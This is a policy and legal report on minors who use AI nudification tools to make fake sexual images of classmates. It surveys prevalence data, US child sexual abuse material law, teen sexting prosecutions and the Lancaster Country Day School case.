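# Who Answers When Minors Make Sexual Images with AI: Tool Makers, Platforms and Young Users

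## How minors make sexual images of classmates with AI, and who is involved

Since 2023, schools in several countries have dealt with pupils who used AI to turn ordinary photos of classmates into fake nudes. In this report, a "generated sexual image" is a sexual image of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. A "nudification tool" is an app, website or model feature that produces such an image from an ordinary photo. In an early case, in October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey put social media photos of more than 30 girls through a nudification app. The school temporarily suspended one boy, according to *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey report by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and media.

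Faked nudes are older than AI, but they used to take skill and time. A teenager now needs neither, because a company's nudification tool makes the image. Other companies advertise the tool, sell it and distribute the image. The law can therefore place responsibility on the young user (anyone under 18 who makes or shares such an image), the tool maker, the platform where the image is shared, or several of them at once. A sensible choice depends partly on what each of them could have prevented.

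### From a photograph to a public post

In an invented but typical case, a 15-year-old boy copies a clothed photo of a classmate from her social media account. Nobody is well placed to stop him at this point. She could make her account private, but he could use a team photo from the school website instead. His parents and teachers could only have acted earlier, by telling him what a fake sexual image does to the person in it and that making one can be a crime.

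Next the boy looks for a tool. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse online, has surveyed young people about how they find them. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 24 of 1,200 respondents aged 13 to 20 admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else. Of those 24, 71% had learned of the tool on social media and 53% through a search engine, and 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store. These percentages are only hints, because the group is so small and more of its members had made images of adults than of minors. They do point to companies that could reduce the supply of these tools without dealing with the boy himself. An app store can refuse to list a tool, a social network can refuse its advertisements, and a payment firm can refuse to process its customers' payments. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes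 — they're making them* describes letters that San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sent in July 2026 demanding that Apple and Google remove 13 apps. A parent who controls app downloads on the boy's phone can also block a tool there.

A minor uploads a classmate's photo and receives a fake sexual image. If the tool runs on its developer's servers, the developer has both the request and the result, and can refuse the request or withhold the result. For some images, this is the only chance to intervene. Of the 24 people in Thorn's sample who had made such images, 27% had never shown them to anyone. If a picture stays on one phone, no platform can take it down and no school will hear of it.

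Common Sense Media asked teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it was shared. Disappearing stories were the most common answer (55%), followed by private group chats (48%) and one-to-one messages (45%), while 37% mentioned pupils sharing it in person at school. Much of this sharing is hard for platforms to monitor. A company can scan public posts, but it cannot read end-to-end encrypted chats on its servers, so it mostly depends on someone reporting the image. Other members of the chat can report it, or at least decline to forward it. Victims often don't report. Of the 82 people in Thorn's survey who knew of a deepfake nude of themselves, 35% had reported the person responsible to an app or platform, 34% had told a parent or other trusted relative, and 23% had gone to the school.

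Once a school knows about the images, it can call the police, discipline the boy and protect the girl from further humiliation, but it can also make matters worse. A Louisiana middle school expelled one victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images; the authorities eventually charged two boys, according to Associated Press' *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025). Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania failed for months to pass a report to the police. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, told Education Week (2026) that school policies should tell pupils whom to report to, as well as threaten punishment. Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported a survey in November 2026 that found many educators poorly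 informed about the risk. Pupils can also be poorly informed. When researchers raised generative AI with girls at two British independent schools for *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, the girls first thought of ChatGPT and essay plans.

Finally, a member of the chat posts the picture publicly. The platform's role is clearest at this stage. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires it to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, but this does not delete the copies on classmates' phones.

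### How much control each kind of tool leaves its maker

A purpose-built nudification tool makes people in photographs appear nude. Its maker usually runs the software on its own servers, knows what customers want from it and could end the harm by closing the service. But outsiders lack the means to compel the maker, who may be anonymous or abroad.

General image generators, such as the one in xAI's chatbot Grok, also have lawful uses, such as drawing posters and retouching holiday photos. The company that runs a generator can block requests, check results and close accounts as long as the model stays on its servers. Shutting the generator down would end the lawful uses too, so any legal duty has to specify how much prevention is enough, which is harder to decide than whether a nudification site should exist.

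The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, so anyone can download them and run or modify the model on their own computer. The developer can shape the model before release, but afterwards cannot see or refuse requests or recall copies. Other people may later modify the model, and the websites that host modified versions can control their distribution in ways the original developer no longer can. An app may also run on another company's open model, so "the tool maker" may be two parties who know very different amounts about what the customer is doing.

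Consumer products probably matter most in school cases. The makers in Thorn's sample mostly used apps from app stores, and 30% said they had not needed to download anything. If larger samples confirm this, app stores and hosted services are better places to intervene than the open models behind these products, at least for teenagers.

### How many minors make these images or appear in them

Survey results vary widely, mostly because their questions differ. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found that 2% of American teenagers had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) found that 55% of respondents had made a nudified image. *Hand in Hand*, a CDT report by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), measured what pupils had heard about at school. UNICEF, the United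 Nations children's agency, published figures from 11 countries in February 2026.

| Survey | Sample and fieldwork | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 survey | 1,200 people aged 13–20, US, September–October 2024 | Has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you? Have you made them of someone else? | 6% depicted, 2% made |
| Thorn, 2025 survey | 657 teenagers aged 13–17, US, November–December 2025 | The same two questions | 4% depicted, 2% made |
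| Common Sense Media | 1,314 teenagers aged 13–17, US, November–December 2025 | Have you created AI-generated nudes or sexual content? (of anyone, fictional characters included) | 8% made |
| Steel | 557 teenagers aged 13–17, US, January 2025 | How often have you, or your peers, used these tools, with or without permission? | 55% made one, 36% depicted without consent |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 pupils in grades 9–12, US, summer 2025 | Have you heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with your school in the past school year? | 12% had heard of one |
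| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Has anyone turned images of you into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year? (paraphrase) | At least 1.2 million children, up to 1 in 25 in some countries |

Thorn and Common Sense Media were in the field in the same weeks, and 2% and 8% can both be right. Thorn asked only about real people other than the respondent. Common Sense Media counted any AI sexual content, including pictures of people in revealing clothes, and among teenagers who had made some or knew a maker, 51% said that it showed fictional characters. On being depicted the two come close. In the Common Sense Media survey 44% of teenagers had seen AI sexual content, and 11% of those had seen it of themselves, which works out at about 5% of the whole sample against Thorn's 4%. (Some of those 5% may have made the picture themselves.)

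The CDT figure reflects how widely students hear about these images as well as how many are made. A thousand students could answer yes because of the same image, and an image nobody talks about would not be counted. CDT (2024) had put the share at 15% of students for the previous school year. The later fall to 12% means that a smaller share of students had heard about such images, but students may not have made fewer of them.

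Steel's numbers require more caution. The 55% refers to teenagers who used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, which is different from faking a classmate. The sample may explain the 36% who reported a non-consensual image. Steel showed 9,098 parents the questions in advance, and 967, about one in ten, agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed, 264 gave an age outside the range the panel was supposed to supply. The answer scale had one option for "never" and four for yes, so careless clicking raises the totals. Steel removed respondents who failed attention checks, but an estimate six to nine times Thorn's needs support from a second study before anyone bases policy on it.

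The Thorn figures also have weaknesses. Both surveys recruited minors through their parents, the 2025 one used an opt-in panel, and 2% of 657 is only about 13 people. Makers have reason to lie, and victims may not know about the images. Boys were also more likely than girls to say someone had made an image of them (5% against 2% in 2025), although the victims in school cases in the news are mostly girls. Extortion of boys by strangers could explain some of this mismatch. Even so, the most defensible estimate is that 4% to 6% of American teenagers know of a fake nude of themselves and about 2% admit having made one of somebody else. In a school of 1,000, that means 40 to 60 pupils depicted and about 20 makers.

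The number of AI-generated abuse images reported to the US child protection clearing house rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to the Associated Press. This count is a poor substitute for surveys because it does not separate schoolchildren from adult offenders.

### Child sexual abuse material and altered photographs

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of people under 18. US federal statutes still call it child pornography and require "sexually explicit conduct", which covers sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area. Since 1996 the definition has included pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in such conduct. Many AI-generated sexual images of classmates meet this definition, but a simple nude image may not, because courts consider pose, focus and setting when deciding whether an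 image is lascivious. This gap is one reason for separate laws on intimate images. UNICEF more broadly counts any sexualised image of a child made or manipulated with AI as CSAM.

The federal definition makes no exception for makers who are children. Steel notes that it has no safe harbour even for images that teenagers make consensually, and that prosecutors use their discretion instead. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 20% of those aged 13 to 17 thought it was legal for a minor to make deepfake nudes of another minor.

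Images are speech, and the First Amendment protects even repellent speech unless it falls within an exception. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court created an exception for sexual images of real children. It reasoned that producing the images involves abusing a child, that circulating them prolongs the injury because they are a permanent record of it, and that the trade in them pays for more abuse. Twenty years later, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, the Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a minor. Ferber's reasoning did not apply because no child is abused to make a picture of a wholly invented one. Congress responded in 2003 with measures that included an offence covering depictions of minors even when no real child is involved, though prosecutors must then generally prove that the depictions are obscene.

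A fake nude of a classmate falls between the two cases. The face is hers, but the body is invented and no one abused her to make the image. In 2002 the Court remarked that altered pictures of real children are closer to Ferber, but it did not decide the point because nobody had challenged that part of the law. Federal appeals courts have since upheld it. In United States v. Hotaling (2011), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect images in which a man had put girls' faces on adult bodies, because the girls were at risk of reputational and emotional harm. The Sixth Circuit upheld damages for two girls on similar grounds in Doe v. Boland (2012), and the Fifth Circuit followed in United States v. Mecham (2020). In United States v. Anderson (2014), the Eighth Circuit doubted that Ferber's exception covered such images, but upheld the law as a narrow means of protecting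 children.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court accepted a respectable counterargument in State v. Zidel (2008), holding that a state could not punish mere possession of composite sexual images of minors when no child had taken part in a sexual act. This reasoning has more force when a boy keeps the image to himself. It is weakest when the image spreads through a class, because that harms the girl whether or not the body is hers, and this is also when schools most need the law.

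### Juvenile court, Section 230 and three routes to responsibility

An American minor who breaks these laws normally goes to juvenile court. A judge, usually sitting without a jury, decides whether the minor did what would be a crime for an adult. That finding is called an adjudication of delinquency and is legally distinct from a conviction. The judge then orders supervision, treatment or placement in an institution, with rehabilitation as the stated aim. Minors have a right to a lawyer and to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Their records are usually closed to the public, although some states require registration for certain sexual offences. Courts can transfer older teenagers on serious charges to adult court. Many cases never reach a judge because prosecutors offer diversion, which means dropping the charges in return for education, supervision or repairing the harm.

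Companies have a different defense. Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. If the girl sues the messaging service over the picture in the group chat, the service will invoke Section 230 and probably succeed. The law doesn't protect companies from federal criminal charges, and it doesn't protect a company that helped create the content, even in part. A tool maker can argue that the boy chose the photo and gave the command, as he might with any editing program. The girl can answer that the company's model produced everything that makes the picture sexual. Her argument fits the wording of the statute better, so tool makers face more risk from civil suits than platforms do.

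Criminal law, regulation and civil liability also require different proof. A prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed an offence, usually with knowledge or intent. This is easier to prove against the boy than against a company whose staff never saw the image. A regulator can fine a company for breaching a general duty, such as removing images on time, without proving who was hurt. In a civil suit, the girl seeks compensation and needs only to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. She can sue the boy, the tool maker and the platform together, and rules on sharing damages determine how much each pays. She can win against the boy and an anonymous firm abroad but collect nothing, because a 15-year-old rarely has money and the firm may never respond to the suit.

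## Teen sexting prosecutions in the United States

A civil suit against a 15-year-old may yield nothing, but a prosecutor can still take him to juvenile court. American prosecutors were already doing this to teenagers for sexting, or sending sexual images by phone or internet, well before nudification tools existed. In most of the court cases, minors had taken the images of themselves. These prosecutions are the best evidence so far of what happens when a state applies child pornography law to children, although the person pictured had usually helped to make the image, which is never true of a generated one.

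### What police did with sexting cases

The best national figures date from 2008 and 2009. In *How often are teens arrested for sexting?* (2012), Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell sent questionnaires about sexual images produced by minors to a stratified national sample of 2,712 law enforcement agencies. They also interviewed investigators by telephone about a representative set of 675 cases from those years. They estimated that police across the country had handled 3,477 such cases in the two years (95% confidence interval 3,282 to 3,672). In all the cases, the investigators themselves judged that the images counted as child pornography under the relevant statute.

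The researchers classed a case as "aggravated" if an adult took part or a minor did something malicious, abusive or non-consensual. Wolak and colleagues defined "experimental" cases as those involving only young people, with no intent to harm and no reckless misuse. *Sexting* (Wolak and Finkelhor, 2011), a bulletin based on more than 550 cases, had already set out these categories. The case counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated by applying the survey's percentages to its national total.

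| Type of case | Share of cases | Estimated cases | Arrest rate | Estimated cases with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated, adult involved | 36% | 1,250 | 62% | 780 |
| Aggravated, minors only | 31% | 1,080 | 36% | 390 |
| Experimental | 33% | 1,150 | 18% | 210 |

So about 600 of the cases with an arrest involved only minors, or 300 a year nationwide. A boy who fakes a nude of a classmate would fall under the aggravated cases involving only minors, and police made an arrest in 36% of those. The category is broad, so that rate is a poor predictor for generated images. But it suggests that police often chose not to arrest even when one minor had wronged another.

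In the police survey by Wolak and colleagues, sex offender registration applied in only "a few unusual cases". Walsh, Wolak and Finkelhor (2013), in *Sexting*, surveyed prosecutors and found that when they filed charges, most chose felonies for producing child pornography, and that 16% had had a sexting case that ended in registration. The journal review *Minors and Sexting* describes the sample as 378 state prosecutors who had worked on technology-facilitated crimes against children. Of these, 62% had handled a sexting case involving juveniles and 36% had ever filed charges in one. The two surveys' registration findings are compatible because the police survey measured the share of cases, while the 16% includes any prosecutor who had ever had even one case end in registration.

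Police data cannot show how common sexting is, or how many incidents parents and schools settled themselves. In a companion survey of young people, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Youth Sexting* (2012), 28% of those who had appeared in or created sexting images had either told an authority or been found out by one, according to the medical news site MDedge. Those authorities included parents and teachers, so the police heard of fewer cases. For *How Risky is Online Sexting by Minors?* (2024), Finkelhor, Sutton and colleagues surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28, and 23% said they had sent sexual pictures or videos of themselves before turning 18. The United States has more than 45 million people aged 18 to 28, which implies that over ten million of them had done so. The roughly 1,700 police cases a year are very few by comparison, and probably unrepresentative, because the police hear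 of a case only if somebody complains or comes across the pictures.

An arrest rate also doesn't show what happened afterwards, including whether a court made a finding against the minor. Nobody appears to have repeated the national survey, whose cases predate Snapchat, most state sexting laws and AI image tools.

### Early cases in Florida and Pennsylvania

In 2004 a 16-year-old girl in Florida and her 17-year-old boyfriend photographed themselves having sex and emailed the pictures from her home to his account. They showed the pictures to nobody else. The sex was lawful at their ages, but the state charged her with producing or promoting images of a child's sexual conduct, a felony when an adult does it. She argued that the right to privacy in Florida's constitution protected her. In B.B. v. State (1995), the Florida Supreme Court had relied on that right to stop the prosecution of a 16-year-old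 boy for consensual sex with a girl of the same age. The trial judge rejected her argument. She pleaded no contest, kept her right to appeal and was put on probation.

In A.H. v. State (2007), a Florida appeals court ruled two to one against A.H. The majority thought that teenagers could not reasonably expect such pictures to stay private, since relationships end and either partner might show or sell them. It added that making the pictures could itself cause psychological harm and that she was too young to weigh the risk. Judge Padovano, dissenting, thought B.B. decided the case, and objected that the state was using a law against the abuse of children to punish a child for her own mistake. The majority had good reason to worry about leaks, but these pictures had not leaked, and A.H. was one of the two people a leak would have hurt.

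Under a sexting law Florida passed in 2011, a minor who sends another minor a nude picture commits a non-criminal violation the first time, punishable by eight hours of community service or a $60 fine. But the older law still applies to pictures of sexual conduct, so the reform would not have ruled out the charge against A.H.

In October 2008, staff in a Pennsylvania school district found pictures of nude and partly dressed girls on pupils' phones, which boys had been trading. The district attorney, George Skumanick, threatened to charge the pupils who had the pictures, and also girls who appeared in them, unless they accepted probation and completed an education programme. The programme required the girls to write about what they had done and why it was wrong. Three girls, including two whose picture showed no nudity, refused along with their parents, and the families sued.

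A federal judge barred the prosecutor from charging the girls while the suit went on. By the time the appeal was heard, Skumanick's successor had dropped the threat against two of them, leaving one girl and her mother in the case. The Third Circuit unanimously upheld the order in Miller v. Mitchell (2010). A prosecutor may not threaten charges to punish people for using a constitutional right, and the court found that two such rights were at stake, the girl's right not to write a confession she disagreed with and her mother's right to decide what to teach her about the episode. The prosecutor also had no real case against the girl, because appearing in a photograph is not evidence that she kept or sent it. The court did not decide whether the picture was child pornography.

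Diversion was meant to be the lenient option in Pennsylvania. Offering it is ordinary and lawful when a prosecutor has good evidence, but in this case the offer pressured girls against whom the prosecutor could prove nothing. The state legislature created separate sexting offences for minors two years later.

### State v. Gray and In re S.K.

The sender in *State v. Gray* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case, was far less sympathetic. A 17-year-old boy with Asperger's syndrome had spent a year making anonymous calls to a 22-year-old woman who used to work for his mother. He then sent her an unsolicited picture of his genitals. He was already required to register as a sex offender because of an earlier adjudication. The state charged him with telephone harassment and with dealing in depictions of a minor, himself, engaged in sexually explicit conduct. After a juvenile court found him guilty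 of dealing in depictions, the state dropped the harassment charge, which described what he had done to the woman. That left only the charge that treated him as a dealer in child pornography. He received 150 hours of community service, 30 days of confinement and another order to register.

Six of the nine justices upheld the finding. They reasoned that the statute applied to any "person", which includes a minor, and that the legislature had expressly excluded minors from another offence in the same chapter but not from this one. The legislature had also said it aimed to stamp out child pornography at every level of distribution. The majority refused to decide whether the state could prosecute two teenagers who swap pictures willingly, because this boy's picture was unwelcome. The boy also argued that prosecutors rarely charged teenagers and had singled him out. The justices answered that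 prosecutors have wide discretion and that he had no evidence of an improper motive.

Justice Gordon McCloud, writing for the dissenters, relied on Gebardi v. United States (1932). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not prosecute a woman for conspiring in her own transport across state lines for sex, because Congress had passed the law to protect women like her. McCloud read this as a general rule that a statute protecting a class of people does not make them criminals for their own exploitation unless the legislature clearly provides for it. Without the rule, she pointed out, the state could prosecute a 12-year-old whom an adult had groomed into sending pictures. The majority thought the precedents mostly concerned accomplices and conspirators, whereas this boy had acted alone. McCloud replied persuasively that the woman in Gebardi could not be a conspirator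 because everyone, including the government, accepted that she could not be guilty of the main offence.

The Juvenile Law Center's *State of Washington v. E.G.* describes the brief that the Center and other advocacy groups filed in support of the boy. The court ruled against him, but in 2019 the Washington legislature largely limited the felony to adults and to pictures of children under 13, and created lesser offences for minors who pass on pictures of other teenagers.

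Maryland's highest court soon faced a case of consensual sexting, an issue Washington's had avoided. A 16-year-old girl, S.K., had a group chat with two close friends, where they tried to outdo one another with silly photos and videos. She sent them a one-minute video of herself in a sexual act. The act was lawful because Maryland's age of consent is 16. She later fell out with one of the friends, a 17-year-old boy, who persuaded the other friend to go with him to the school's police officer. The other friend testified that the boy had bragged that S.K. would go to jail and had spread the video around the school. The boy testified that he had been worried about S.K. and had shown the video to nobody.

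S.K. cried when the officer interviewed her. She thought he had come to stop the video from spreading. He read S.K. her rights but did not tell her she was a suspect, and she wrote a statement admitting she had sent it. The state charged her with filming a minor in sexual conduct, distributing child pornography and displaying an obscene item to minors. The juvenile court dismissed the filming charge for lack of evidence that she had held the camera, and found against her on the other two. It ordered about three weeks of electronic monitoring, then supervised probation with weekly drug tests and an anger management class. It did not order her to register as a sex offender. By the time of her hearing, the state had charged neither of her friends.

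In *In re S.K.* (Getty, 2019), six of seven judges upheld both findings. Getty wrote for the majority that the word "person" plainly includes minors and that the court could not invent an exception. The judges reinstated the obscenity finding, which a lower court had thrown out because the statute listed films and computer discs but not files sent by text message. Getty acknowledged there may be compelling reasons to treat teenage sexting differently and urged the legislature to consider them. Judge Hotten, dissenting, found it perverse to prosecute a girl under a law designed to protect her, when the spread of the video had already kept her out of school for a month.

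The ruling drew angry reactions. In an article for a sexual assault coalition, state delegate David Moon (2019) complained that the supposed perpetrator and the supposed victim were the same girl. Stern (2019), in *Maryland's Unjust Court Decision on Sexting*, identified the most practical danger, which is that a teenager whose picture is being shared can no longer safely ask for help, because she would have to admit that she sent it.

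After the lower court's decision in the same case, a delegate from S.K.'s county had introduced a bill in Maryland's legislature to decriminalise such conduct by minors. He conceded that the draft was too broad and asked colleagues to amend it, but the committee took no action after the March 2019 hearing. In January 2021, the law review comment *From LOL to OMG* (2021) was still calling for an exemption.

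### Why the law reached the minor in the picture

Getty's history of Maryland's statute shows how this happened. The legislature wrote the first version in 1978 to target people who used children in pornography for profit, and it covered only obscene material and children under 16. In 1985 the legislature added distribution, without requiring that the distributed material be obscene. In 1989 it raised the age limit from 16 to 18, so a 16-year-old could lawfully have sex but not film it. Each change made it easier to convict adult offenders. Together they reduced the distribution offence to knowingly sending a sexual image of a minor, with no requirement of abuse, profit or a second person's involvement.

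The legal definition caused little trouble when making and distributing sexual images of minors required equipment and a market. Once teenagers carried cameras that could send pictures, it covered ordinary, if unwise, behaviour by many of them. Judges who read the definition literally had no obvious way to limit it, and they left the remedy to legislatures that had not yet discussed the problem.

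The Maryland majority had a respectable argument against an exception for consent, but it works against only one of S.K.'s two arguments. If a picture were illegal only when the minor had been unable to consent to the sex in it, a prosecutor with images from abroad might have to prove the age of consent in the country where they were made, for a child nobody can identify. S.K.'s other argument, which Hotten also accepted, was that the "person" and the "minor" must be different people. That reading would exempt only the person pictured, so prosecutors of adult dealers would have nothing new to prove. Even the state agreed that the two had to be different people in the statute's first paragraph, which concerns causing a minor to take part.

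### Lesser offences, education and registration

By 2019 most states had amended their laws. Getty counted 21 states without any sexting legislation, although the footnote lists 23. The new laws gave prosecutors options between a felony charge and no action. Connecticut made possession or transmission by a minor a misdemeanor, Illinois treats the minor as someone in need of supervision, and New York allows an education programme instead of an adjudication. Colorado's lowest tier is a civil infraction for exchanging a private image, with a fine of up to $50 or a class on the risks. It applies only if the young person reasonably believed that the person pictured had sent the image or agreed to have it sent. Massachusetts, which Getty listed as having no sexting legislation, passed a law in 2024 that steers most minors who share explicit images of other minors into an educational programme.

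Pennsylvania's 2012 law grades offenses by harm. A minor who sends a nude picture of themselves commits a summary offense, the lowest grade. Sending one of another minor is a misdemeanor. Making or sending such a picture without the other minor's consent, in order to harass or distress them, is a more serious offense. Florida protects a minor who receives a picture without asking for it, reports it and does not pass it on. That protection seems especially useful because a picture sent to a group chat can leave a dozen bystanders in possession of an illegal image within a minute.

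Most of these reforms left the old charges available. New Jersey offers first offenders light punishment and court-ordered therapy, but prosecutors there can still bring child pornography charges against children as young as 13, according to New Jersey 101.5's *How NJ laws and prosecutors treat kids caught sexting*. A lesser offence can even bring more teenagers into the justice system if prosecutors use it in cases they would once have dropped as too trivial for a felony charge.

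Sex offender registration depends heavily on the state. A registered offender must report an address and other details to the authorities, sometimes for decades, and may appear on a public list. Federal standards require states to register juveniles only if they were at least 14 at the time of the offense and committed one of the most serious sexual assaults, but states may go further. In Maryland, an adult convicted of distributing child pornography must register, while a judge decides whether a minor adjudicated delinquent for the same offense has to.

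A Colorado case, People in Interest of T.B. (2019), shows how arbitrary the result can be. A teenage boy had swapped nude selfies with two girls he was seeing. Police found the girls' pictures on his phone in 2013, after arresting him on an unrelated sexual assault charge, and a court adjudicated him delinquent for sexual exploitation of a child. Under the $50 infraction Colorado created in 2017, he might only have been fined for the exchange, but the change did not cover earlier conduct. The state's supreme court upheld the finding, and he was liable to register as a sex offender.

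A minor who is kept off the sex offender register can still face lasting consequences. Hotten's dissent in S.K. mentions a college application form, used by more than 600 institutions, that asked whether applicants had ever been adjudicated guilty. Maryland's sentencing guidelines also count a recent delinquency finding against an adult defendant. S.K.'s case was closed and sealed in September 2018 after she completed probation, but many states do not seal juvenile records automatically.

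There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. The national police survey was done too early to measure their effects, and no comparable study seems to have followed. It is therefore unknown whether sexting education reduces repeat offences, or whether teenagers in states with lesser offences report abuse more readily. Restorative conferences are better studied, though the trials dealt with other kinds of youth crime. The case for the sexting reforms rests mainly on proportion, because a class or a small fine does less damage than a felony if both are equally poor deterrents.

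### How far the sexting cases apply to generated images

All three dissents relied on the fact that the accused minor was also the minor in the picture, which is not true of a boy who fakes a nude of a classmate. In the Washington Supreme Court case, Justice McCloud noted that a member of a protected class can still be liable for harming another member, citing a Nevada boy who had abused his four-year-old cousin. If the Washington boy had helped exploit other minors, she wrote, "That would be a different case." Even the judges most opposed to these prosecutions would therefore have allowed one over a generated image of another minor.

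The privacy argument from Florida also fails for generated images. A.H. wanted to keep a picture between the two people in it. The girl in a generated image never agreed to any picture, so her privacy counts against the boy. Lampe (2013), in *A Victimless Sex Crime*, argued for decriminalising consensual teen sexting, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the picture has a victim. Several sexting laws make the same distinction. In Colorado, a boy who knows that the girl never agreed faces more serious charges than the sexting infraction. Pennsylvania prosecutors brought felony charges in the Lancaster Country Day School case although the state had a sexting law.

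On free speech, by contrast, the boy with the fake has a better argument than the boy in Washington had. The Washington court upheld its statute partly because it covered only images of actual children, and the body in a fake is invented. After Hotaling and similar federal rulings, though, the argument will usually lose. Some legislatures have also addressed the point in advance. In 2019, the year its sexting bill failed, Maryland extended its ban on possession to certain computer-generated images, partly to target deepfakes. As Graeff set out in *Douglas A. Brasse v. State of Maryland*, the provision covers images that an ordinary person would take for an actual, identifiable child under 16. This leaves an odd gap for schools, because the provision covers a fake of a 15-year-old but not one of a 16-year-old classmate.

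Advice not to send nudes does not carry over well to AI-generated images either. In the survey by Finkelhor and colleagues, 37% of those who had sexted as minors had also suffered some form of image abuse before 18, against 2.8% of those who had not. (Only a fifth of the people invited took part, and some were recalling events from a decade or more earlier.) Teenagers who never sent a nude were much safer from abuse that used real pictures, but not sending nudes gives no protection against a tool that can make a sexual image from a team photo.

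The sexting cases offer a closer parallel to the maker of a fake in the person who passes on someone else's picture. In Pennsylvania, boys traded pictures of girls, and in Maryland, someone spread S.K.'s video around her school. The Maryland prosecutor pursued S.K., who had trusted her friends with the video, and by the time of her hearing had charged nobody with spreading it. The Pennsylvania district attorney made the same threat against a girl who had only appeared in a picture as against the boys who had traded it. A girl depicted in a generated image has committed no offence, so she can go to the police without admitting to one. Her friends may be less safe, because anyone who received the picture and kept it, even as evidence for her, may technically possess illegal material. A rule like Florida's, which shields recipients who report, would help them.

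Some arguments for leniency in sexting cases rest on the age of the accused, so they still apply when there is a victim. Teenagers are impulsive and most can change, which is why the United States has juvenile courts. A boy can stay on a sex offender registry into adulthood whether he photographed himself or faked a picture of someone else. Registration makes sense, if ever, when there is good reason to expect further sexual offences, and making one fake nude is weak evidence that he will offend again.

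Prosecutors will also have at least as much discretion as they had over sexting. No state will prosecute every teenager who makes a generated sexual image. In the sexting cases, who was prosecuted depended on things like a quarrel between friends, a phone search in an unrelated investigation and one district attorney's opinions about girls. Washington's highest court accepted that kind of selection when there was no proof of bad faith, so judges will rarely grant an unlucky teenager relief. Prosecutors could instead publish criteria in advance. British police, for instance, have a formal way to close a consensual sexting case without charge. For generated images, sensible criteria would distinguish a boy who made one picture and deleted it from one who made dozens and shared them to humiliate the girls. The harm-based grades in Pennsylvania's sexting law are a workable starting point if the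 legislature makes clear that they cover fakes.

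## The Lancaster Country Day School case

Pennsylvania's best-known case involved two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school. In 2023 and 2024 they made about 350 AI-generated sexual images of at least 59 girls under 18. They apparently meant the images only for each other, and other pupils found out by accident. Criteria based on how many images a boy made and whether he meant to humiliate anyone would therefore give a mixed answer. The case is unusually well documented because the court opened its hearings to the public.

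### The tip and the six-month delay

Scolforo (2026) reported in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that the boys took their source pictures from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats. They exchanged the results in a private chat room on Discord, a messaging platform. In November 2023 one of them posted an image in a different room used by other pupils, apparently by mistake. A pupil there deleted it and removed him from the room, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office.

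The same month, the school received an anonymous tip through Safe2Say Something, the state attorney general's school safety tip line. The tipster named a pupil and repeated a rumor that he had AI-altered nudes of other students. The head of the school later told police that the boy had denied it (Scolforo, 2024, *A teen boy has been removed from school*). The school contacted neither the local police nor ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline.

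Half a year later, a mother collecting her daughter from school found her crying about naked pictures of herself. The mother told the principal she would call the police if the school did not, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). Parents went to the police in May 2024, and the school filed a ChildLine report on June 4. Detectives seized one boy's phone in August. Investigators found 347 images and videos in Discord's records and identified 60 victims, one of them an adult. Forty-eight were pupils at the school, and the other 12 knew pupils there.

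The families now suing allege that the boys kept making images until at least May 2024. If so, an early call to the police might have protected some of the girls. Nobody has published how many of the images were made after the tip, the figure that would best show the harm caused by the delay.

In November 2024 most of the high school students walked out of class and marched around the campus. A week later the school announced that its head and the president of its board had left.

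### Charges, admissions and disposition

The district attorney charged each boy with about 240 counts in December 2024. Nearly all came from charging four overlapping offenses for each of the 59 girls: sexual abuse of children, dissemination of photographs, possession of child pornography and possession of obscene material depicting a minor. On March 12, 2026, the boys, by then 16, admitted to 59 felony counts of manufacturing CSAM, conspiracy to commit that offense and one misdemeanor, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). Judge Leonard Brown adjudicated both boys delinquent.

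The admissions left open whether the law at the time covered AI-generated images. Pennsylvania had passed a law against AI-generated CSAM in 2024, but it took effect only on December 20, two weeks after the district attorney charged the boys. The Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' press release about the bill, *Legislation to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors in PA*, described using AI to generate such material as "not currently prohibited under law". Prosecutors had to rely on the older statute and called the images "morphed", meaning that the boys had combined pictures of real children with adult or virtual nudity.

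After the final hearing, a defense lawyer said the case had raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues" to be settled in some other case. She did not list them, but one was probably whether the older statute covered these images. The federal rulings on composite images suggest that prosecutors had the better argument on that question, but the court never had to rule on it because the boys admitted the charges.

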